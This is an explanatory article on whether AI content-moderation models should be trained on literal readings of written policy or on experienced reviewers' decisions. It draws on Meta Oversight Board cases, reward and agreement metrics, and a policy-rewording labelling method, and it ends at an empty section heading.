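# Training AI content moderators on the written policy or on expert reviewers' decisions

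## The two kinds of label and the choice between them

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and which must come down. For years, large platforms have paid people to apply their written content policies, with software to catch spam and other easy cases. Large language models can now do much of that work, but training one requires posts labeled with the correct verdict. A platform can use the verdict that follows from reading the policy literally, or the verdict of an experienced reviewer from trust and safety, the industry's name for the staff who deal with abuse. The reviewer also considers the purpose of the rule and makes exceptions that aren't written down. The two verdicts agree on plain cases, but when they differ, the platform has to choose which one to use as the label.

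The choice carries more weight in 2026 because models now decide cases that people used to decide. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside review contractors. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of the company's human review requests. A standard trained into a model affects every post the model handles, so an error in it reaches more posts than one reviewer's misreading would.

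### From policy and post to verdict

A language-model moderator takes a policy P and a post x and returns a verdict. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, described the simplest arrangement, in which the operator writes a policy document and gives it to the model as a prompt together with the text to classify. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a working version. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. The operator puts the policy in the system message (the standing instructions) and the post in the user message, and can ask for a single character back: 1 if the post violates the policy, 0 if it does not. When the rules change, the operator edits the policy text without changing the model.

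Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) treat the same task as a classification problem in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They combine an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt, and the model produces a probability that the content violates the policy. If the probability reaches a chosen threshold, the verdict is "violation". Their sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the x that a real moderator receives can include more than the post being judged.

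Labels are used both to train moderation models and to check them. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025), describes an older pipeline in which people label posts under written guidelines and a model learns from those labels. A platform that instead puts the policy straight into a model's prompt doesn't need labels for training, but it still needs them to check that the model interprets the prompt as its writers meant it. The paper notes that this check often means comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgments.

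### Two labels for one post

The text label is the verdict that follows from reading the policy literally and applying it to the post. It depends on those two things and nothing else:

text label = T(P, x)

The expert label is the verdict an experienced reviewer gives, and it has more inputs:

expert label = E(P, x, context, precedent, purpose)

Context means facts outside the post, such as who wrote it and what is going on in the country. Precedent means how the team decided similar cases before. Purpose means the harm the rule exists to prevent. Experts apply unwritten intent when they rely on purposes, exceptions or priorities that the policy does not state.

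A hypothetical platform has one rule: "remove posts that offer or ask for prescription medicines". It receives three posts. The first advertises sleeping pills for sale. The second is a hospital's request for donated insulin. The third reads "new batch in, same as last time, message me", and the account's regular buyers know what the batch is.

| Post | Text label | Expert label | What the expert adds |
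|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Seller's advertisement | remove | remove | nothing |
| (b) Hospital's appeal for insulin | remove | keep | purpose: the rule exists to stop unsafe dealing |
| (c) Coded offer | keep | remove | context: the account's earlier sales |

The rule is over-inclusive because it covers the hospital post, which it was not meant to prohibit. It is also under-inclusive, since it misses the coded offer that it was meant to catch. Borderline content consists of posts like these, on which careful readers disagree with each other or the experts' decisions differ from the written policy.

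A strict reader could fairly object that the rule covers a coded offer of medicines, because it is still an offer of medicines. The two disagreements therefore have different causes. The experts know something about the coded offer that the literal reader does not. If the account's sales history were added to x, as Meta's prompt format would allow, the text label might well change to "remove". In the hospital case everyone has the same facts, and the appeal would still be a request for prescription medicine if more were added. The experts keep it up because they decline to apply the rule as written.

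Meta has faced a real case like the hospital's. In April 2022, when Sri Lanka could not pay for imports, a medical trade union there asked on Facebook for donated drugs. In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that the post broke the rule against asking for pharmaceutical drugs but that Meta was right to leave it up. Meta had used a "spirit of the policy" allowance, which it grants when a strict reading of a rule produces a result at odds with the rule's rationale. The allowance ran from April 27 to November 10, 2022, after which Meta went back to enforcing the ban. The same request would therefore have stayed up in October and come down in December. Since the wording of the rule and the post would have been the same both times, no function of P and x alone can give both answers.

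The policy's introduction in that case lists "to encourage safety" as an aim, but users could not learn from the public rules that this aim could override the prohibition below it. The aim also did not settle the case by itself. The World Health Organization warns that donated drugs may be expired or badly stored, so a cautious expert could have cited safety as a reason to remove the post. Because an expert label is a judgment about purpose, two experts can label the same post differently.

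### How a label becomes a reward

A platform can train on a label in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the training procedure gives the model a prompt together with the correct answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning the model answers first and a program scores the answer. The score is the reward, a number that training then pushes the model to increase. The simplest reward for a moderator is:

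reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, 0 otherwise

Liu and colleagues use this formula as one part of their reward, alongside parts for the format, length and quality of the model's reasoning. The label is the formula's only information about correct moderation, so everything the platform believes about its policy or its purpose has to reach the model through the label or through any extra parts of the reward. If a model removes the hospital's appeal, the formula gives it 1 with the text label and 0 with the expert label.

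Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes the consequence easy to calculate. ("Policy" in this name means the model's own way of answering and has nothing to do with content rules.) GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and compares each score with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the hospital prompt eight times, with six removals and two keeps. Under the text label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each removal gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each keep about −1.73. Under the expert label, every reward flips and the mean becomes 0.25, so each removal gets about −0.58 and each keep about +1.73. The update is the same size but in the opposite direction.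 The labels agree on the seller's advertisement, so the choice between them makes no difference there. The dispute is therefore only about which label to use for posts where the two differ.

If all eight answers are removals, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post under either label. A model that never keeps the hospital's appeal therefore cannot learn the experts' exception from this reward alone.

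Operators of systems that skip training face the same choice. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies a post by retrieving similar past cases and taking a vote over their labels. To change the policy, the operator updates the case library, relabelling cases where necessary. The operator must still decide whether each label records what the rule literally required or what an expert decided.

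### Whose decision, and which text

"Expert decision" can refer to the work of different kinds of people. A policy expert writes the policy or decides escalated cases, and may consider the policy's purpose when deciding. A frontline reviewer decides large volumes of cases under detailed instructions, usually with little discretion. Many frontline reviewers work for contractors such as Accenture, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names as a supplier to Meta. A crowd worker labels posts for a fee per task, often for a research project, and may never have worked in moderation.

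The Sri Lankan case shows how much the first two can differ. Reviewers escalated the post twice before it reached Meta's content policy team. Only internal teams working on escalated cases could grant the allowance, which frontline reviewers then applied to similar posts as another instruction. A frontline reviewer's "keep" decision in May 2022 therefore recorded someone else's judgment about purpose. A "remove" decision by the same reviewer a month before the allowance would have been close to a text label, whatever the reviewer thought about the shortage.

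Companies also mix these groups. In the workflow Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and policy teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to label more. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares new models with its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment, while heise online reports that the training data included reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Results may not carry over from one group to another, especially from crowd workers to policy experts.

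The "literal text" is not uniform either. Palla and colleagues describe layers of documents, some of them private, from platform-wide principles through product-specific policies to detailed annotation guidelines. In the Sri Lankan case, the public rule allowed discussion of the "affordability" of drugs, and internal guidelines explained this with examples such as discounts and price comparisons. The Board relied on those examples when it found a violation, and noted that the public wording did not include them. A full content policy includes both the public rules and any internal enforcement guidelines, so an outsider who reads only the public rules may arrive at a different text label from an insider who reads the whole policy just as literally.

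Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured how much the choice of policy text affects models' moderation decisions. They divided the policy of Bluesky, a social network, into 242 words of label descriptions, 1,574 words of rationale and 1,198 words of enforcement detail, and gave models different combinations. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took the enforcement detail from the rules of Hive, the automated service that applies some of Bluesky's labels. Adding detail roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts and brought their verdicts closer to the reference labels. The researchers assigned those labels using Bluesky's taxonomy, so the study compares models with careful outside readers, not with Bluesky's own experts.

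A platform can sometimes resolve a disagreement between the two labels by adding to its written guidelines. If the invented platform adds the line "appeals by hospitals are allowed" to its internal guidelines, the text label for the insulin post becomes "keep" and matches the expert label, without the expert changing her mind.

### Measuring agreement

A platform can measure how often the two labels differ by applying both to the same sample of posts, called a double-labelled set. When violations are rare, the share of posts on which the labels match can be high even if one labeller misses every violation. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts unsafe, so a labeller who approved every post would have agreed with them 97.3% of the time.

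Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of posts on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree if each removed the same number of posts but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts, 40 have "remove" as their text label, 40 have it as their expert label, and 30 have it as both. The labels then match on 980 posts, or 98%. By chance they would match on 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so kappa is about 0.74. For comparison, kappa was 0.813 between the two researchers who labelled each Bluesky post, before a third settled their disagreements.

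Kappa treats the two labellers alike, whereas precision and recall score a moderator against one set of labels taken as the truth. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the moderator flags. The two can differ widely. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so it was right whenever it flagged a post but missed most of what the researchers considered unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. For Bluesky's system it was 0.22.

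A model that reproduces the text labels perfectly on the 1,000 invented posts has an F1 of 1 against those labels. Against the expert labels, its precision and recall are both 30 out of 40, so its F1 is 0.75. Posts like the hospital's appeal lower its precision, and posts like the coded offer lower its recall.

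## Where the written rule and experienced reviewers disagree

If a platform's literal moderator scores an F1 of 0.75 against the expert labels, the platform knows that the experts' decisions differ from the written policy on some posts, but not why. The cause matters for training. If the experts relied on facts about the account, the platform can give the model those facts. If a reviewer misread the rule, the label is wrong and the model shouldn't learn from it.

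In real cases, reviewers' decisions differ from the written rule for seven reasons. The rule may cover too much, cover too little, contain a vague word, or conflict with another rule. The reviewer may have context that the rule doesn't account for, or may follow a settled exception that nobody wrote down. Sometimes the reviewer makes a mistake, which can look to an outsider like a deliberate exception.

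### Why general rules misfire

Legal philosophers argued about this problem long before platforms had moderators. H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 article, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought general words have a core of settled meaning, where an official can simply apply the rule, and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where the official has to decide on other grounds.

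Lon Fuller replied the same year that even core cases can be in doubt. Suppose a group wants to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule's writers meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that readers have to consider a rule's purpose in every case, and that easy cases look easy only because the purpose is so obvious that nobody notices relying on it.

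Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) traces the problem to how people make rules. A restaurant owner who wants to spare customers from disturbance bans a category that often goes with it, such as dogs. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it does nothing about a customer who shouts. The owner could make fewer errors with a more detailed ban, but a category short enough to write down will nearly always include some harmless cases or miss some harmful ones.

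Schauer argued that if officials drop a rule's wording whenever it conflicts with the rule's purpose, the rule no longer constrains them. Officials who keep to the wording will reach some bad results, but others can predict their decisions, and officials who judge purposes badly do less damage. A platform faces much the same trade-off when it chooses between text labels and expert labels.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

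The Sri Lankan appeal for medicines resembled Fuller's truck, because the rule's wording covered it. Meta banned "attempts to donate or gift pharmaceutical drugs" and requests for such drugs, unless the post discussed their "affordability, accessibility or efficacy" in a medical context. The Oversight Board treated the trade union's call for others to donate drugs as a request. Meta's internal guidelines illustrated "accessibility" with advice to buy an allergy drug at a particular pharmacy, and the Board found that the appeal did not fit this exception, so the rule, read literally, required removal.

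The rule's purpose favored the opposite result, though less clearly than in Fuller's example. Besides the risk of bad donations, the Board saw a risk that such posts would help people misuse drugs or trade them illegally. It still held that the acute need outweighed these risks. Sri Lanka imported 85% of its medical supplies, and local authorities and aid organizations could guard against bad storage and misuse. Meta ended the allowance after new donations and credit lines eased the shortage, because its teams judged that the risk of abuse outweighed the remaining benefit.

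The exception also had limits that didn't follow from its purpose. Meta told the Board that the allowance covered the Sri Lankan market, but that its system for routing posts by market might also include Sinhala posts from abroad. Meta did not mention posts from abroad in Tamil, the country's other official language. A model trained on the resulting decisions could learn to treat the same appeal differently depending on its language, even though no expert had intended that.

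The Oversight Board's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage* concerns a rule that seemed too narrow. In January 2024 a beautician's Instagram account posted a video in which she does a 14-year-old girl's make-up for her wedding, along with details of her bridal services. The video was viewed about 10.9 million times, and 203 users reported it. Meta's rule banned content that "facilitates" forced marriage, and its internal guidance defined facilitation as coordinating the "transportation, transfer, harboring of victims". That definition doesn't include doing a bride's make-up, and human reviewers repeatedly left the video up. After one of Meta's outside partners escalated it, the company's policy and subject experts took it down.

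Those experts agreed that the policy's wording didn't cover the video. They classed it as "support" for child marriage, which no rule mentioned, and removed it because the policy was meant to stop the exploitation of people. The Board upheld the removal for a different reason. It found the word "facilitates" vague and thought Meta had defined it too narrowly. The Board read it to include any material aid, which covered beauty services for the wedding.

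The Board and Meta gave the video the same label for different reasons, and which reason is right affects what Meta should do next. If the Board is right, Meta can widen one internal definition, and the video's label under the written policy will change to "remove". If Meta is right, it needs a new ban on "support", a word it told the Board it had not defined in this context. The Board's members disagreed about whether anyone could write such a ban clearly enough. Meta also said it would have assessed the video differently if the beautician had not stood to make money, so its experts' exception was narrower than their stated reason suggests.

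Vague words cause trouble in news reporting too. In 2022 Meta's policy on dangerous organizations banned "praise" of groups in its most serious tier, which the Oversight Board noted included the Taliban. In *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the Board overturned Meta's removal of a news outlet's report on a positive Taliban announcement about education for women and girls. A literal reader of the ban still had to decide whether repeating a group's good news amounted to praising the group. This question falls in Hart's penumbra, and two careful readers could give different text labels without either one consulting the rule's purpose.

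### Rules that conflict

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption quoted a protest chant, "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei". As the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) recounts, Meta's public rule banned "threats that could lead to death". Its more exact internal guidance told reviewers to generally leave "death to" statements up. But if the target belonged to one of the high-risk categories on a confidential list, which included heads of state, reviewers had to remove the post even when the context made clear that nobody meant it literally. The reviewer followed this guidance and removed the cartoon, and Facebook barred the user from posting for seven days.

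Meta's policy team reviewed the post again after the Board took up the case. The team still thought the post broke the rule against threats but restored it under the newsworthiness allowance, a published exception for posts whose public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta was in effect resolving a conflict between two written rules. A literal reader can't settle that conflict from the text alone, because the exception requires someone to weigh public interest against risk.

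The Board thought there was no conflict to settle. Language experts confirmed that Iranian protesters commonly use the chant to criticize the regime, meaning "down with Khamenei". In the introduction to its policy, Meta acknowledged that people often call for violence "in non-serious ways". On this reading, the post contained no threat and needed no exception. But the Board did not want to permit the phrase everywhere, and it considered a universal rule on "death to" slogans impossible. It said "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would carry a much greater risk, given the fatwa against the novelist and the recent attempt on his life.

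Meta's experts had not been consistent about the chant either. They had made a general allowance for it three times before, during protests over fuel prices in 2019 and around an election and water shortages in 2021. In May 2022 they issued guidance to remove it, but not to penalize the author if an escalation team made the decision. In August they restored the cartoon, but the decision had no effect on identical posts. In September they made a general allowance for another Iranian phrase, "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered more directly threatening.

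Meta explained that it had become more hesitant to grant broad allowances because the public had criticized an earlier one, which permitted "death to" statements during a different crisis. Some of the variation in the expert decisions therefore reflected this caution, and a model trained on those decisions could not distinguish it from a judgment about danger.

A ban on images of child abuse protects the children in them, but people also share such images to expose abuse. The Oversight Board asked Meta for an exception covering non-sexual abuse by adults when the user wants to condemn or report the abuse and viewers can't identify the child. The Board asked that only escalation teams apply it. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated in June 2026, lists the company as still assessing whether the request is feasible.

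### Context and exceptions outside the text

Much of what moderators rely on never appears in a policy or a post. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied this in 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. The researchers, from a consultancy and Google's Jigsaw unit, spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members. They had moderators talk through particular decisions, watched moderator-only channels, and compared the communities' official rules with what people did. The moderators were volunteers running their own communities, and paid trust-and-safety staff may behave differently.

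A moderator of a subreddit on gender and identity had to judge a long comment in which a user wrote "I'm a real woman". The phrase could have been a statement about the user's own identity or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked at the user's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed the comment under the rule against discrimination. The rule was clear enough, but someone reading the comment literally, without the user's history, would have had to guess which meaning was intended.

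Context can also include what is likely to happen next. In another subreddit, a long-standing member wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator accepted that the user did not mean to start violence but removed the comment because the phrase had set off fights there before. A model given only the user's profile would not have enough information to reproduce this decision, which depended on the community's history.

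Paid reviewers sometimes see only part of a post. The Board has asked Meta to make sure that moderators can see every image in a multi-image post before deciding, even when the system sends them only one. A reviewer who sees one image out of five is labeling different content from what users see. If the reviewer's verdict differs from the label the written policy gives the whole post, the difference does not come from the policy's unwritten intent.

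Abonizio and colleagues also found established exceptions to the posted rules. A subreddit that banned self-promotion let members advertise their own projects on "Promo Fridays". A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks but kept a "conflict-resolution" channel where members called each other names, sometimes for hours. Moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there, and members had to learn these limits from experience. All 13 communities had some such "release valve". The sample is too small to show how common these exceptions are elsewhere, but in these communities, labels based on the posted rules would have been wrong for some routine posts by the moderators' own standards.

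A community can easily write "except on Fridays" into its rule, but the limits of the UFO channel would be harder to put into words. Moderators in the study did not always agree, even with the same evidence. Abonizio and colleagues ask whether designers should calibrate a model to the published rules or to the norms that moderators enforce. They warn that a tool trained on guidelines alone will diverge from human judgment for reasons the model has no access to.

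Large companies also have established exceptions to their written rules. Before and during the Sri Lankan crisis, Meta allowed similar appeals for medicines in Lebanon for nine months in 2021, in Cuba for three months in 2022, and in Ukraine from February 27, 2022. The Oversight Board said Meta should consider adding a standing exception to the policy when it repeatedly grants an allowance for the same purpose. Meta had already told the Board that its protocol for future crises listed this allowance as an option. The formerly unwritten exception had therefore become partly written for people inside the company with access to that protocol.

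An exception that seems unwritten may only be unpublished. The Board asked Meta to publish an exception that allows pictures of bare-chested indigenous women in some circumstances. If that exception is written in Meta's internal guidelines, reviewers who apply it are following the text, even though an outsider comparing their decisions with the public nudity rule would think they were departing from it. In that case, a platform training its own model can include the exception in P.

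### When the reviewer is wrong

In a private Facebook group for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a user asked how to discuss the condition with a doctor and mentioned the drugs Adderall and Xanax. Meta removed the post under its rule on regulated goods. According to Meta's *Advice on Pharmaceutical Drugs* (2021), the company later decided that the removal was an error and restored the post. Someone who saw only the removal could have mistaken the reviewer's error for policy and plausibly concluded, for example, that Meta's experts suppress talk of widely misused drugs because it attracts dealers.

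Meta later called the removal of the Iranian cartoon incorrect, but the Oversight Board found that the reviewer had followed the guidance. The guidance itself had produced the bad result, so deleting the removal from a training set as noise would hide a real disagreement between the text and the experts.

Experts make mistakes as well. In a case about a veiled threat, the Board concluded that Meta had misread the post even after escalation, and asked for a yearly check on the accuracy of such decisions, including missed threats against human rights defenders. So a reviewer's seniority doesn't show whether a departure from the text was deliberate. A recorded reason helps more, because an auditor can use it to check whether the reviewer identified an exception or overlooked a line of the policy.

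### The "spirit of the policy" allowance

Meta's allowance, which lets a policy's aims override its specific rules, is the best-documented procedure for deliberately departing from a rule. Meta's *Policies* explains that each section of the Community Standards opens with a "Policy Rationale" giving the aims, then lists what users may not post. The allowance covers every section, and Meta has used it both to keep posts up and to take them down.

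Only internal teams handling escalated cases can grant such an allowance, as in the Sri Lankan case, and teams with expertise in safety, human rights or a particular region may take part. A "narrow" allowance covers a single post, while a "scaled" one, like the Sri Lankan allowance, covers everything that meets certain criteria. Meta told the Oversight Board that scaled allowances had been a minority of allowances over the previous three years. It also said that its criteria for granting and ending them in a crisis varied with the policy and the situation.

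At the time of the Sri Lankan decision in 2023, the Community Standards did not mention the allowance, and Meta did not tell people who reported a post that it had applied the allowance to that post. The Board accepted that a company moderating globally needs some catch-all to prevent clear injustices, but it called "secret, discretionary exemptions" incompatible with Meta's human rights responsibilities and asked the company to publish the criteria for using the allowance.

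Meta agreed only in part. In its June 2023 reply, *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka*, Meta promised a public explanation with examples by the end of that year, and the total number of scaled allowances. It refused to notify users who had reported a post, arguing that cases vary too much for a standard message, and refused to list its past allowances, citing privacy and safety. Meta was still working on the public explanation when the Board decided the child-marriage case.

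Meta also says in the reply that it considers a post non-violating once it has found that the post fits the spirit of the policy, but the Board counted the Sri Lankan appeal as a violation that should stay up. This matters for anyone using Meta's decisions as labels. If a company's records contain only the final status, an appeal that experts allowed despite the written rule looks the same as a harmless post that the rule never covered. The double-labelled set would need to record the verdict under the policy's text separately.

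The Oversight Board is more worried about the allowance when Meta uses it to remove posts. Users who read the rules and stay within them can't foresee that Meta will take a post down for violating their spirit, so the Board wants such removals to be exceptional. Meta seems to recognize a difference too. It gave the beautician no strike, a mark against an account that can lead to restrictions, because she had broken the spirit of the policy but not its letter. By that reasoning, an expert who removes a post the text allows, such as the coded offer of medicines in the earlier example, needs a stronger justification than one who keeps a post the text bans, such as the hospital's appeal.

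### How few reviewers may look past the text

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoPE* that most experienced reviewers are not free to consult the purpose of a rule. CoPE is a small language model that labels posts under whatever written policy the operator supplies. Its developers say that escalation and policy teams can draw on a wider understanding of what the platform wants, but work too slowly to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions. Frontline reviewers and machine-learning models make nearly all the rest, and platforms largely forbid those reviewers to use discretion. Policy writers aim for unambiguous rules that hundreds of people will apply in the same way, and they keep adding detail to cover edge cases.

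If that is right, applying unwritten intent is mainly the job of a small escalation team, and a model that follows the text closely does what most human moderators already do. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, so the argument suits their product, and they give no figure for the "tiny fraction". Meta's statements to the Oversight Board still support their argument. Meta said that moderators working at scale must follow internal guidance and can't carry out the contextual analysis its policy teams do. It granted only 68 newsworthiness allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022.

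The argument fits centralized platforms better than Reddit, where the volunteer who reads the post often also decides what the rule is for. It is also based on the number of decisions, but a single decision by an escalation team can settle thousands of posts. Under the Sri Lankan allowance, frontline reviewers had to leave up a whole category of appeals for more than six months, although none of them could have granted the allowance. In the Iranian case, the Oversight Board wanted Meta to issue a similar allowance for the protest chant. In a later case about a woman confronted on an Iranian street, the Board asked for criteria that would let at-scale moderators recognize figurative threats themselves.

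A platform that trains a model on its ordinary log of decisions will get mostly labels that follow the written policy, along with some mistakes and a few expert exceptions that reached reviewers as instructions. The escalation team makes the decisions that involve weighing a rule against its purpose. There are far fewer of these, and they come disproportionately from unusual cases that somebody thought worth escalating.

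## Collecting labels that follow the policy text

To get clean text labels, a platform has to ask people or models to apply only the written policy, and then check whether they did. It can't rely on its ordinary log of decisions.

### Applying one view or recording many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) names two ways of labeling that earlier datasets had often mixed. In descriptive annotation, labelers report their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply a single view set out in guidelines. A company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Disagreement between labelers may be a real finding in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it is a fault to trace, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

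Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered that same question with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.20 for the personal opinions, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Asking annotators to apply a standard raised agreement only when the standard was detailed. The study measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they read the guidelines as the writers intended. The researchers expect some subjectivity to remain under any guidelines, since no document covers every post and annotators have to fill the gaps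 themselves.

Text labels are prescriptive, but expert labels are neither clearly prescriptive nor clearly descriptive. The platform isn't asking for the expert's personal opinion, but it can't point to a document that states the view she is applying. If two experts disagree about an unwritten exception, nobody can look up who is wrong.

Even with good guidelines, people drift away from the text. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, described the problem in a talk that Iyer published in *Transcript* (2024). He said reviewers read the rules, form a rough idea of them, and work from that idea until a manager corrects them. He recalled asking 12 Facebook employees, each with a year's experience of reporting child sexual abuse material, to decide separately which images to report. They agreed only about 40% of the time.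 He also recalled that when Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rule against anything "sexually explicit" led moderators to remove photos of people kissing and holding hands. They may well have been following the text as they understood it, but the phrase meant something else to the people who wrote it. Willner's examples are recollections, not published measurements, and he has a stake in automated moderation as one of CoPE's developers.

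### Testing a policy against a model

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a procedure for finding such gaps before a policy reaches reviewers. Policy experts write a policy and use it to label a small number of posts. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its choice, look for ambiguity in the policy, and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. If GPT-4 is too expensive to run on every post, the operator can use its labels to train a much smaller model.

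OpenAI claimed that the procedure cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, OpenAI's tests found that the model labeled posts about as well as lightly trained people. Well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, though often narrowly. Willner recalled a better result from his time at the company, where he and a couple of engineers had GPT-4 agreeing with his own decisions more than 90% of the time within a week or two. That result directly compares a model reading a policy with a policy expert, but Willner didn't say how many posts the comparison covered or how many of them were violations.

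The procedure can also put unwritten intent into the policy text, but only if the experts are slightly careless. Suppose an expert labels the hospital's insulin appeal "keep" out of habit, while GPT-4 applies the rule against asking for prescription medicines and labels it "remove". She rereads the policy because of the mismatch, finds that her exception is missing, and adds it. If she had labeled the post strictly by the wording, as OpenAI instructs, both labels would have been "remove" and she would have had no reason to reread the rule.

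Willner and Chakrabarti advise people writing policies for models to define each key term once, split broad categories into narrow ones, and list what a category excludes before what it includes. They found that when a hate speech policy didn't specify which groups it protected, models often left out groups such as women or added unintended ones such as hobbyists. Models also tended to put a post in the first category that fit, so writers can favor the categories they most want to get right by listing them first. A model's "literal" verdict can therefore depend on the order of sections, which a human reader might not treat as part of the policy's meaning.

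### Binocular Labeling

Chakrabarti and colleagues built the training data for their small moderation model, CoPE, with a method they published in December 2025 and call Binocular Labeling. It doesn't need a set of expert answers at the start. It compares a tool's verdicts under two wordings of the same policy, as follows:

1. The team drafts a policy, called Main, that defines a harm and lists what violates the policy, what doesn't, and some borderline examples.
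2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites Main in different words while keeping the meaning, format and length. The team corrects odd phrasing by hand. The result is called Alt.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool powered by GPT-4, labels a collection of posts under Alt and then labels the same posts again under Main.
4. The team sets aside every post on which the two labels match and reads only the mismatches. For each one, they decide which label is the more faithful reading of Main, and correct the Alt label if necessary.
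5. They revise Main to clear up whatever caused the mismatches, using SafetyKit's explanations as clues, and have the language model rephrase the new version.
6. They repeat the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. People then go through the remaining discrepancies and fix the final labels.

If two wordings of the policy with the same meaning produce different verdicts on a post, the difference probably comes from a vague phrase or a missing definition. The team can then spend its time on those problems and skip the thousands of posts that get the same verdict under every wording.

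F1 needs one set of labels to serve as the truth, but here it doesn't matter which, because swapping the two only swaps precision and recall. The formula becomes:

F1 = 2 × (posts flagged under both wordings) / (posts flagged under Main + posts flagged under Alt)

The score excludes posts that are allowed under both wordings, so a large number of harmless posts can't inflate it. If 100 posts are flagged under each wording, at least 91 must be flagged under both for the wordings to pass. The team did this for seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy to train CoPE.

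### One round on the medicines rule

The invented platform's rule from earlier, "remove posts that offer or ask for prescription medicines", can serve as Main. A language model might rephrase it as "take down content in which someone tries to supply or obtain drugs that require a prescription", which becomes Alt. The platform runs both versions on 500 posts. Main flags 40 of them, Alt flags 46, and 36 appear on both lists, so F1 is 72/86, or about 0.84. The team has 14 mismatches to read, four that only Main flagged and ten that only Alt flagged.

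One of the ten is the question "Which pharmacy near the station still has insulin?" The tool kept it under Main because the writer was asking for information, not for insulin, but removed it under Alt because she was trying to obtain insulin. The team decides that the verdict under Main is more faithful and adds a line to the policy: "Asking where a pharmacy sells a medicine is not asking for the medicine." On the next run, Main flags 38 posts and Alt flags 40, with 37 in common. F1 is now 74/78, or about 0.95, and the team stops revising.

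| Post | Under Main | Under Alt | Does the team read it? | Final text label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's advertisement | remove | remove | no | remove | remove |
| Hospital's appeal for insulin | remove | remove | no | remove | keep |
| Coded offer | keep | keep | no | keep | remove |
| Question about pharmacies | keep | remove | yes | keep | keep |

The team never reads the two posts on which the policy and the experts differ, because no fair rewording of the rule changes their labels. The hospital's appeal still asks for a prescription medicine, and the coded offer still looks innocent because the evidence is in the account's history. The method will find cases where the rule's wording is unclear, such as Hart's bicycle, but not cases where the wording is clear and applying it wouldn't serve the rule's purpose, such as Fuller's memorial truck.

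The method still produces labels that follow the policy text, since "remove" is the correct text label for the hospital's appeal. But a platform that also wants to find rules with bad results needs another way to do so, such as having experts label a random sample of the matching posts.

### Longer rules and more readers

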